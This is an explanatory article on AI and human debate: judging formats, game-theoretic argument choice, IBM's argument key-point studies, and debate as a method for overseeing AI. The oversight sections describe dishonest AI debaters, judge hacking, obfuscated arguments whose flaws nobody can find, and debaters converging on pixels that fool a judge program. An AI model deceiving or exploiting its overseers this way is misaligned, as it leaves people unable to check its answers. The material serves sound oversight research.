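# Predicting and matching human debaters with AI, and how debate judges decide

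## What a debate move is, who judges it, and why AI oversight depends on both

In a debate, one side defends a statement, called the motion, and the other attacks it. Most debates end with a verdict from a judge, who may be a trained official, an audience member, a paid study participant or a computer program. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) study debates partly to find out whether a machine can argue as people do. Some also hope to use debates between AI systems to check answers that no human could check alone. For both purposes, researchers need to know what debaters choose to argue and what makes a judge prefer one side.

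*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) uses as its running example a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", held before a live audience in the American series Intelligence Squared. The team against the motion argued in its opening that millennials volunteer more than any other generation, citing a figure of 73 percent who had volunteered for a nonprofit in 2012. The team for the motion later replied that young people volunteer because it helps with college applications or because their high school requires it. The team for the motion won because it gained 20 percentage points of the audience vote over the evening, while the team against gained 5.

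The case from volunteering is a *position*, a main line of argument that a side can take on a motion, whatever its wording. A *move* is a debater's choice at one point in the debate. The team for the motion attacked the motive and left the 73 percent figure unchallenged. It could have disputed the figure, conceded it and argued that volunteering doesn't pay off student debt, or ignored the subject. Some researchers use the word more strictly. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025), a study of how large language models (programs that generate text) handle informal debate, describes the moves of a formal debate as a specific set that both players must keep to. A player who knows that set can use it to work out a strategy. Public debates have no such set, so their moves are harder to predict.

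The verdict covers the whole debate. Nobody can tell from a 15-point margin whether the reply about college applications won over a single listener.

### Four things that predicting a debater can mean

The claim that an AI system can predict and reproduce a human debater combines several abilities. The easiest is naming, from the motion alone, the positions likely to come up. For the millennials motion, a list that included debt, college and volunteering would do well, since all three were prominent in the opening speeches. But the list doesn't show who will use which position, or when.

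Guessing the next reply from the transcript so far is a separate task. The system reads up to and including the volunteering argument and has to guess that the reply will attack motives. It might succeed even with a mediocre list of positions, because an opponent's last point narrows the options, or fail even with a perfect list, because most points have several decent answers.

Imitating a particular person's choices requires knowledge of that person. *Simulating a Cambridge Union Debate With Multi-Agent LLMs* (t1mchee, 2026) describes how a blogger who had won a place in a Cambridge Union debate in February 2026 tried to simulate it beforehand. The line-up included AI researchers, a member of parliament and a professor of international law. Such a simulation could produce a plausible debate on the motion and still get every speaker's choices wrong.

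An AI can also match human debaters by performing at their level, whether or not it argues as they would. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), the language model Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2 percent of 100 written debates against 20 experienced human debaters. This win rate doesn't show whether the model made the arguments a human would have made in its place. Raters generally scored the model higher than the humans on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, and about equal on most measures of substance.

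An AI can match human debaters' results while making very different moves. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems shifted people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since practised against the AI. The unconstrained systems therefore seem to have won largely by writing more text, faster, than any human can type, so their success is poor evidence that they could have predicted the debaters' moves.

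Predicting a debater's arguments also doesn't guarantee debating well. A teammate who has heard a speaker's favourite arguments for years may be able to predict them and still lose when using them, and an accurate imitation of a weak debater would also debate poorly. Evidence for one of the four abilities should count only for that ability until someone tests the others.

### The formats and their judges

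British Parliamentary debating is the format of the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC). Two teams of two speakers argue on each side, and each speaker has seven minutes. Under WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), teams learn the motion fifteen minutes before the debate, and speakers may prepare only with their partner and without going online. Judges rank the four teams from first to fourth. The second team on each side must make new arguments that are consistent with the first team's. This rule spreads a debate over more positions than the speakers might otherwise choose. The judges in charge of WUDC's 2026 tournament produced the current edition of the manual.

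The 2015 text is unusually explicit about how judges should think. They should judge as an "ordinary intelligent voter", someone who follows the news but lacks specialist knowledge, has no settled view on the motion and is not fooled by sophistry. WUDC concedes that hardly anyone fits this description. On this account, a speech is persuasive when the speaker gives plausible reasons for thinking a claim true and important, and explains them clearly and forcefully. Neither cleverness nor a large number of arguments earns credit in itself. Judges also may not credit a speech they found irrational on the grounds that it would have convinced an ordinary voter. When a judge follows these rules, a WUDC ballot therefore records what a trained person thinks *ought* to persuade.

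American policy debate sets an affirmative side against a negative one. High-school events follow manuals such as the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2026), which contains event rules and judging instructions. The curriculum from NDI, a democracy-promotion organisation in Washington, has students write an affirmative case and a negative case and then learn to debate the evidence. Because these cases are written before the round, anyone who has seen them knows a good deal about the positions debaters will take, but much less about how they will reply to each other.

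In Oxford-style debate, two sides address a live audience. The Intelligence Squared version that Zhang and colleagues studied has teams of two or three experts, who give seven-minute opening speeches, hold about half an hour of open discussion and close with two minutes each. The audience votes before and after, and the side that gains more percentage points wins this *swing vote*. In 2019, IBM's Project Debater, a computer system, argued for subsidising preschool against Harish Natarajan, a former grand finalist at the world championships. CNN (2019) reported that agreement with the motion fell from 79 to 62 percent while disagreement rose from 13 to 30, so Natarajan won even though most of the audience still agreed with the motion. The rule keeps a popular side from winning on its popularity alone, but it also gives that side less room to gain. A side that starts at 79 percent can gain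 at most 21 points, while one that starts at 13 percent can gain up to 87.

Some studies use the Oxford format but replace the audience with other judges. In the Llama experiment, five independent raters read each anonymised debate, named a winner and scored the debaters from 0 to 100 on eleven dimensions of quality.

One-to-one persuasive conversation has no opposing team. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI system about a neutral, non-political topic.

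The person who decides in such an experiment is also the person being persuaded. A tournament judge or a rater hears both sides and says who argued better, whereas this participant hears one side, and only the participant's own doubts and questions can test it. A claim that a competent opponent would easily refute can therefore go unchallenged for the whole conversation. An Oxford-style audience is an intermediate case, because its members hear both sides but vote their own opinion of the motion, which a WUDC judge must set aside. A system that excels on one of these measures need not excel on the others.

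### AI debate and consultancy

*Scalable oversight* is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. A person who can check a summary of a short letter may be unable to tell whether a long proof or a legal analysis is sound. An AI system trained on that person's approval could then learn to produce work that only looks sound.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems debate each other. Both see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each system is trained to win as often as it can. In practice, the two debaters are usually one underlying system arguing against itself (Anthropic, 2023). The judge only has to follow the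 argument, without solving the problem, and each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In an idealised mathematical setting, this lets a weak judge settle questions far too hard for the judge to solve alone.

To test whether debate works with people, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Two debaters who had read the story defended different answers, one right and one wrong. The judge had not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and the short passages they chose to reveal, which the software marked as genuine quotations. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue the debate.

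In that experiment, the judge's score is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge extended the debate. A perfect score is zero, and a judge who extends the debate twice and ends at 80 percent on the correct answer scores about −0.42. A debater's score is log₂ of the probability that the judge gives to *that debater's* answer. The difficulty is that this rewards debaters for persuading the judge even when their answer is false. Debate therefore works as oversight to the extent that arguing for the correct answer is the best way to persuade the judge.

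Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions, with no opponent. Michael and colleagues assigned their consultant the wrong answer half the time to model the worst case of training on human approval, in which an articulate expert may be misleading the only person checking. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) covers a milder variant, open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend and the judge is a weaker language model than the adviser. Consultancy also resembles ordinary chatbot use, since a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*.

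The case for adding an opponent rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. It could fail because people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, a habit psychologists call belief bias. If a debater opens with a falsehood the judge already accepts, the opponent may be unable to change the judge's mind. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises the related worry that debaters may come to surpass their human judges in persuasion and deception, leaving it unclear whether those judges could still decide accurately. If they could not, training would reward *judge hacking*, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

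The claim can also fail when the judge is attentive. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a debater wins with a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. According to the same paper, a developer would have to show, among other things, that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions at issue.

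Evidence from human tournaments is relevant to AI debate, but the two differ. In the original proposal, neither system has to defend an assigned side, and both may give the same answer. A system also needs to expose a flaw in only one of its opponent's arguments, whereas leaving the others unanswered hurts a competitive debater's chances. Experiments such as the one with the science-fiction stories do assign sides, so they are closer to tournaments than to the proposal.

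### The claim that skilled debaters converge

A common intuition is that skilled debaters converge on the few positions that are logically strongest. If so, an AI system that is good at logic could predict most of what a strong opponent will argue without knowing anything about the opponent. This would also bear on the reliability of judges, since judges who respond to logic would reward the same arguments that the debaters had reason to choose.

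The proposal for AI debate contains a similar but idealised idea. Irving and colleagues imagine two agents debating where someone should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They never discuss Bali's beaches, because optimal play follows a single line of argument, and an agent who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses. Human debaters on a public motion do not play optimally, and the intuition about them concerns all the positions they draw on, so it needs its own evidence. The intuition also contains three claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

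*Few* means that a motion has a small number of distinct positions, counting differently worded versions of the same case as one. A researcher can test this by collecting many arguments on one motion and grouping them. The count will depend on how coarse the groups are and on the debate format. In a British Parliamentary round, the second team on each side must find something new, so these rounds produce a wider range of positions than debaters would choose on their own.

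*Shared* means that different debaters, working independently, pick the same positions. If a motion had only six positions on each side and good debaters split evenly among them, a complete list would be easy to write but would barely help predict which position any one speaker would pick. Debaters can also agree because they had the same coach, or because the same ideas come to mind in fifteen minutes without the internet.

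*Logically strongest* means that debaters favour these positions because the reasoning behind them is best. Debaters can also share a few positions for other reasons, such as familiarity or judges' known preferences. To test whether logical strength is the reason, a researcher needs a measure of it that does not come from the verdict. For a question about a short story, the text settles which answer is right, although a correct answer can still have bad arguments in its favour. No such text exists for the debate on subsidised preschool, and calling Natarajan's arguments stronger because he won the vote assumes what needs to be shown.

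## What game theory says about which arguments debaters should choose

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Game theorists can work out what each side in a debate should argue if both know how a judge will respond, but not which argument on the motion is logically strongest. A debate with one winner is a *zero-sum* game, because any increase in one side's chance of winning lowers the other side's chance by the same amount.

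### A game in which debaters converge

On an invented motion, the proposition can choose from three positions and the opposition from three replies. Each number below is the proposition's chance of winning before a particular judge for one pairing of position and reply.

| | O1 | O2 | O3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| P2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| P3 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The proposition wants a high number and the opposition a low one. One choice *dominates* another if it gives a better result whatever the opponent does. P1 dominates P3, so no competent team would use P3. P1 does not dominate P2, because P2 does better against O3. But the opposition has no reason to play O3, since O2 gives it the best result in every row. Once the proposition sees this, it has no reason to choose P2. The proposition therefore chooses P1, the opposition chooses O2, and the proposition wins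 55 percent of the time. This pair is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone.

The intuition about skilled debaters holds in this table. Teams that had never met would arrive at the same pair of arguments, and an AI system that had the table could predict both sides. But the numbers depend on the judge as much as on the arguments. Suppose P2 lets a speaker make the most separate points, and a new judge rewards the number of points made. If this raises every P2 entry by 0.15, the row becomes 0.65, 0.60, 0.85. O2 is still the opposition's best reply to every argument, but P2 now dominates P1. The teams therefore choose P2 and O2, and the proposition wins 60 percent of the time.

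The bonus changes no fact about the motion and makes no argument more valid. Any bonus above 0.10 would have been enough, because that was P1's lead over P2 against the reply that matters. Real listeners may give such a bonus, as the success of very long AI replies in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests. The debaters still converge on the position the judge rewards, and someone who watched them all choose P2 might well conclude that it had the best reasoning. An AI system that ranked positions by logic alone would predict P1 and be wrong every time.

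### A game in which they don't

Some games have no stable pair of choices. Here is one with two options a side.

| | O1 | O2 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| P2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the proposition is going to play P1, the opposition should play O2. The proposition should then switch to P2, the opposition should answer with O1, and the proposition should go back to P1. To avoid this cycle, each side can use a *mixed strategy*, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. If the proposition plays P1 with probability *p*, it wins with probability 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) against O1 and 0.4*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) against O2. The opposition will choose the argument that gives the proposition the lower probability of winning, so the proposition does best where the two are equal, at *p* = 1/2. By the same calculation, the opposition should play O1 one-third of the time. Each side then wins half the time.

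A perfect analyst who knew every number in this table could list all the moves but would still guess the proposition's choice only half the time. Always guessing O2 for the opposition's reply would be right two times in three. Better reasoning wouldn't help, because if the proposition's choice were easier to guess, the opposition could guess it too and take advantage.

This assumes that each side chooses its argument before hearing the other. If the opposition hears the position before picking its reply, P1 gives the proposition 0.4 and P2 gives it 0.3, so the proposition plays P1, the opposition plays O2, and both are predictable again. The proposition is also ten points worse off than when choices are hidden. Policy debaters who write their cases before the round are closer to the hidden-choice game, while whoever speaks last is closer to the game where the opponent's choice is known. On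 this reasoning, a final reply should be the easiest move to predict, if the predictor knows what the judge likes.

Irving and colleagues give another reason equally skilled debaters might choose different arguments. In the board game Go, a player who is behind will start a risky fight, which worsens the expected score but raises the chance of an upset. A judge who names only a winner gives debaters the same incentive. A team should play safe when ahead and gamble when behind, so a forecaster also needs to know which team thinks it is losing. Irving and colleagues suggest that a judge who awarded graded scores could discourage such gambles. These gambles include lies and misleading claims, but a losing debater may also look for a subtle argument that turns out to matter.

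### When there is time for only a few arguments

The tables above take the judge's responses as given. In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), the economists Glazer and Rubinstein instead asked how a listener *should* respond to get the right answer from debaters who care only about winning.

In their model, five equally important aspects of a question each favour one side or the other, and the right answer is the side favoured by at least three. Both debaters know which side each aspect favours, but the listener doesn't, and has time for only two arguments in total. Debaters can't lie, because raising an argument means proving that a particular aspect favours their side. There are 32 possible combinations of aspects, so one can compare debate rules by how many combinations lead the listener to the wrong answer.

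Suppose only one debater speaks, and any two arguments are enough to win. The speaker then wins wrongly in all ten combinations where exactly two aspects favour him. A better rule accepts two arguments only if both come from aspects 1 to 3, or if they are aspects 4 and 5. This reduces the mistakes to four. When both debaters speak at once, with one argument each, the best rule leads to five mistakes. The best rule of all has one debater speak and the other reply, and it leads to three.

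Under that best rule, the strength of a reply depends on the argument it answers. The listener accepts only these replies: aspect 2 answers aspect 1, 3 or 5 answers 2, 4 answers 3, 2 or 5 answers 4, and 1 or 4 answers 5. Aspects 1 and 3 therefore fail as replies to each other, although both carry the same amount of information, so whichever debater raises his argument first wins the exchange. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model has this feature.

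In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* (2001), Glazer and Rubinstein also found some sign that people already think this way. They asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most capital cities. The opponent had just shown that it got worse in Bangkok, and the students had time to name only one city where it improved. Half of 38 students chose Manila, and no more than 21 percent chose any one of Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78 percent of another 62 students chose Brussels. A city's distance from the opponent's example has no bearing on whether education improved in most capitals, but a debater who answers Bangkok with Cairo seems to admit that education got worse in Manila. Glazer and Rubinstein see this as part of a general habit, since people in debates often mean more than the literal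 content of their words. The groups were small, and Glazer and Rubinstein call for more experiments before the pattern is treated as established.

Given this result, replies may be easier to predict than a list of equally good arguments would suggest, because the one closest to the last point stands out. But a logical ranking of arguments that ignores what the other side has just said would miss this. Spiegler's *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias* reaches a similar conclusion with a model of debates over several issues, in which arguments against an option affect the outcome more than arguments for one.

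Glazer and Rubinstein mention in passing a debate format that never produces the wrong result. One debater names three aspects as favourable without proving any of them, and the other wins if they can prove that one of the three is not. A single proof is enough because the second debater always knows which claim is false. AI debate relies on the same method, and the main objection to it is that in harder cases the second debater may not know which claim is false.

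### How a short debate can settle a huge question

All possible debates on a question form a tree, in which each branch is something a debater could say at that point. The reason why an answer is right may involve the whole tree, which is far too large to show anyone. Irving and colleagues argue that one path is enough if both debaters play optimally. Each debater always takes the branch that is best against the strongest opposition, so the side that wins on that path could have won against any opponent. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate an opening move in Go learns something about it by watching two champions play a single game.

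They make this precise by replacing the human judge with a computer program, H, that takes an input and outputs yes or no. H runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

- With no debaters, H can settle only the questions that it can answer alone. Computer scientists call this class P.
- With one adviser, H can settle a question if there is some statement *x* that it can check and that proves the answer. This class is NP.
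- With an opponent who replies, the answer is yes if there is an *x* such that, for every reply *y*, H still says yes.

Each additional turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the statement being debated. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is a few lines long because an older theorem shows that every PSPACE problem can be written as such an alternating statement. Two optimal debaters determine whether the statement is true by playing it as a game.

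For example, Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some very large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false. Bob says which half's count is false, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. For a range of about a billion numbers, this takes about 30 rounds. The judge only has to do a little addition and subtraction and check whether that last number is prime. Alice's best strategy is to give the true total at the start.

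This example assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Bob has unlimited computing power, so he can always tell which half of a false count is wrong. Irving and colleagues describe the mathematical results only as analogies. They hope, but have not proved, that training can get close to the equilibrium and that debaters who play slightly less than optimally would still be mostly honest.

Their own experiment came close to optimal play in a very simple setting. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit. The first argued for the right digit and the second for a wrong one, and each revealed three pixels to a judge program that could not see the rest. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time when the six pixels were random and 88.9 percent when the debaters chose them. Accuracy with chosen pixels fell to 74.4 percent when the second program did not have to commit to one wrong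 digit in advance.

Most of the successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, such as calling a 4 a 9. Debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not show the judge a gap where the claimed digit would have a stroke. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes had no such pattern. As in the first invented game, skilled players had converged on arguments that exploited the judge's weaknesses.

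### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tried debate with people, as they report in *Writeup*. They used short physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. But free-form debates didn't give reliable results, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour.

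The debaters did not follow the single path of optimal play. The dishonest ones dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. Both sides often repeated versions of their most compelling point. The team then required each round to narrow the debate to one disputed claim. It also introduced cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent that doesn't know how the debate has gone since. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues thought it also helped in practice, because a dishonest debater could no longer change the meaning of a vague statement after making it.

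It did not help with obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither debater can find. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters can often build such arguments. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number known to be a product of primes, although nobody knows which ones. The honest debater says that it has prime factors and cites a reliable test. The dishonest debater says that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above X. One of these last two claims must be false. But if the honest debater could always say which, they could factor the number, which no known method can do in a feasible time.

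Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried by the physics problems, where they could build such arguments for every question they studied. To build one, a debater chooses a related subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for the subclaim, treats it as established and repeats the step. Someone defending a wrong answer soon has many plausible claims to build on, some of them false, and doesn't need to know which.

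To the judge, this dishonest argument looks almost the same as an honest but complicated one. In both cases, one debater says the argument is sound and the other says it must contain a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

The PSPACE theorem still holds, because a winning reply exists and a debater with unlimited computing power would find it, but it is much less useful. Real debaters have limited computing power, and Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can then trust only conclusions the debaters could verify with their own computing resources. Formally, debaters who run in polynomial time can support only conclusions in a class called MA, roughly those with a proof short enough for an efficient checker to go through directly, and a judge who can check such a proof has little need for a debate.

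### Rules that remove the advantage of obscurity

One reply is to have the honest side write everything out. Under the rules in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), an honest debater with limited computing power can beat an opponent with unlimited power, and the judge has to answer very few questions. But the debaters must produce the complete argument in a form that a human could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is often infeasible, because a computation that is short for an AI system can become far too long when every step has to make sense to a person.

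Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to exploring one path but give the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her case into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each subclaim is, without finding any mistake in her case. Alice then says whether his last estimate was too high, too low or about right, and picks a subclaim to examine next. She gains in proportion to Bob's error if she names its direction correctly and loses in proportion if she gets it wrong. In the last round a human judge decides the remaining claim, and Bob's final estimate is compared with that verdict.

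Suppose Alice's argument hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which one it is. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90 percent is too low. Nine times in ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Hiding the false subclaim no longer helps Alice, because to gain on average she has to know something that Bob doesn't.

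An honest Alice is also worse off than before. If all ten subclaims are true and her conclusion needs every one of them, Bob can pretend that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only *stable* arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. A conclusion that needs all ten subclaims has ρ = 10. A conclusion that needs support from a majority of studies, and has it from two-thirds of them, has ρ = 4 however many studies there are.

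Under the main theorem, an honest prover with a stable argument comes out ahead against any estimator, provided the prover can answer every subclaim in the argument. The theorem also guarantees that, against any dishonest prover, some estimator with not much more computing power than the prover wins on average, even if the argument is unstable. If the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, the honest prover loses and the true answer goes unrecognised, but a false answer is not accepted in its place. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the theorem false, and the July 2026 version corrects the definition.

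Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be misled on some. The equilibrium is of a weaker kind, called a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds to it. They prove that a good strategy for Bob exists, but their method of constructing it can't be carried out because it requires access to the true answers. The proof doesn't establish whether ordinary training would find such a strategy.

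*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents simpler rules for the same class of arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob may object that the conclusion depends too delicately on them, and if he is right, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random to debate next.

Suppose Alice says that a majority of 99 published papers support some claim, and that 66 of them do. If the majority claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be false too, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding a false one by picking at random. If she says that only 50 of the 99 support it, a single bad paper could overturn the majority, and Bob can object. For other kinds of argument, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. He makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible, while ensuring that any set of errors large enough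 to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. That smallest sum is the same ρ as before. If the conclusion is false and Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one.

Over *d* levels of subclaims, one debate exposes a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*. This guarantee holds for every question. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the probability is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would catch a false answer 95 percent of the time. The full tree, with 99 subclaims at each branching, has 970,299 endpoints. Honesty is also a *dominant* strategy for both players, so neither needs to know what the other will do. Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier. Bob needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which parts are false.

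They also prove that no other rules could do much better if the only way to learn the judge's opinion is to ask, because any method then needs on the order of ρ^*d* questions. When every subclaim has to be true, ρ is the number of subclaims, and the debate saves no questions compared with checking them all. Debate under these rules therefore suits fields where many pieces of uncertain evidence point the same way, but not long chains of deduction like mathematical proofs, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking by machine. A skilled debater defending a true answer should choose an argument that still holds if a few of its subclaims are wrong, even over a more elegant chain of reasoning to the same answer.

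### What each proof assumes about the judge

| Result | The debaters | The judge |
|---|---|---|
| Glazer and Rubinstein | Know every aspect and cannot lie | Hears two arguments and applies a rule fixed in advance |
| Irving and colleagues | Play optimally with unlimited computing power | Is a fast program whose verdict counts as correct |
| *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* | The honest side has limited power but writes out the whole argument | Correctly answers a very small number of questions |
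| Brown-Cohen and colleagues | The prover commits first and the estimator has somewhat more power | Correctly decides the last, narrow claim |
| Li and colleagues | An honest prover can answer every subclaim | Correctly decides the last claim, and can confirm that the subclaims support the conclusion |

The last three treat human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions. The oracle's answers define what is true at the bottom of the tree, so it can't be wrong there. The proofs therefore don't cover a judge who gives a bonus of 0.15 for volume. If that judge's errors reached the final narrow claims, the debaters would converge on the judge's answers, mistakes included. Asking again wouldn't help if the judge made the same mistakes each time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human input among the problems future protocols will have to address.

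## How many different arguments people use on one motion

A game theorist can assume that each side has, say, three arguments, but the number people use on a real motion has to be counted. Researchers at IBM, the company behind Project Debater, have counted them for 28 motions.

### A debater guesses what a crowd will say

Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020), in *From Arguments to Key Points*, started with about 30,000 short arguments on 71 controversial topics, such as human cloning and mandatory retirement. Crowd workers, who do small tasks online, had written the arguments under strict length limits. Bar-Haim and colleagues kept the 28 topics that also appeared as motions on the debating website iDebate, removed arguments with low quality ratings or an unclear side, and drew 250 at random for each topic.

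They then needed *key points*, short statements that each sum up many differently worded arguments. They first tried the headlines of iDebate's own points for and against each motion, but some headlines were much more specific than others, and together they matched too few of the crowd's arguments. So a professional debater wrote new key points without seeing any of the arguments. For each side of a motion, the debater spent up to ten minutes listing possible points, merged those that overlapped, and kept at most seven. The debater tried to keep the points crowd workers were most likely to think of, not necessarily the best ones. This took two working days and produced 378 key points, an average of 6.75 per side.

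Eight crowd workers then compared each argument with the key points for its side and marked every match. Bar-Haim and colleagues threw out the work of unreliable annotators and accepted a match if at least 60 percent of the rest agreed on it. Of the 6,568 arguments that remained, 67.5 percent matched one key point and 5 percent matched several, so the debater had anticipated 72.5 percent of what the crowd wrote. Another 4.7 percent matched no key point, including a sensible argument that human cloning should be banned because the world is already overpopulated.

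The annotators couldn't agree on the other 22.8 percent. One such argument was that homeschooling lets parents push fringe views on their children. Some annotators matched it to the point that nobody can regulate homeschools, and others matched it to the point that parents aren't qualified to teach. If every disputed argument belongs under some key point, coverage is about 95 percent.

The debater also listed many points that hardly anyone made. Of the 378 key points, 135 matched fewer than three arguments each, and Bar-Haim and colleagues dropped them from the final dataset. That left 243, or between four and five per side. When they added key points in order of popularity, they needed more than two for high coverage, but the sixth and seventh added little.

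### Homeschooling as an example

On the motion that homeschooling should be banned, the final dataset has four key points for a ban and six against.

| For a ban | Arguments | Against a ban | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools are essential for social skills | 61 | Parents should be free to choose | 28 |
| Parents are not qualified to teach | 20 | It often suits children with special needs or religious beliefs best | 25 |
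| Nobody can regulate homeschools | 15 | Teaching can follow the child's own pace | 21 |
| Schools give a better education | 9 | Schools have a lot of violence and bullying | 21 |
| | | Home is a good place to learn | 13 |
| | | Parents can give a child more attention | 7 |

Bar-Haim and colleagues report 106 arguments for a ban and 116 against, but don't say whether these totals include arguments that matched no key point.

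Both lists are short, but supporters of the ban agree more on their reasons than opponents do. Nearly 60 percent of the matched arguments for the ban are about social skills, while the most common argument against it, parental choice, makes up only 24 percent. Two matched arguments for the ban, picked at random, have about a 40 percent chance of making the same point, compared with about 18 percent for two arguments against it.

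### The count depends on the grouping

The researchers had chosen the maximum of seven key points. In a follow-up paper, *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond* (2020), Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues replaced the debater with a program. It selects short, well-written arguments from the collection as candidate key points and matches every argument to the candidate that fits it best. It then ranks the candidates by their number of matches, removes any that repeat a higher-ranked one, and moves their arguments to the remaining candidates.

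The researchers tried this on the other 43 topics and had people check a sample of the matches. When the program had to place every argument under one of five key points per side, 75.2 percent of its matches were correct, compared with 79.2 percent when it had ten. Doubling the number of key points raised accuracy by only four percentage points, which is good evidence that about five key points cover most of the arguments a crowd makes on one side.

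They needn't be the same five headings, though. For each of ten randomly chosen sides, the researchers compared seven key points from the program with seven from a debater who again hadn't seen the arguments. When every argument had to be matched to a key point, 69.6 percent of the matches were correct with the program's list and 70.8 percent with the debater's. But only 10 of the program's 70 key points were essentially the same as one of the debater's. Another 32 were related, and 28 were remote or unrelated. The debater's points were often more abstract, so one of them could cover several of the program's.

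The program's list for abolishing three-strikes laws, which impose long sentences on people convicted for a third time, shows how much depends on the level of detail. It divided 267 arguments among nine key points. The most popular, with 30 percent, was that the law unfairly punishes people for three minor offences. Another 12 percent went to long sentences for nonviolent crimes, and 5 percent to the law being too strict for some offenders. One could easily treat these as a single position with 47 percent of the arguments. The remaining six points were more distinct:

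- the law doesn't reduce crime (15 percent)
- it prevents offenders from reforming (12 percent)
- it has overcrowded the prisons (8 percent)
- it takes away judges' discretion (7 percent)
- it costs taxpayers too much (6 percent)
- it targets men of colour (5 percent)

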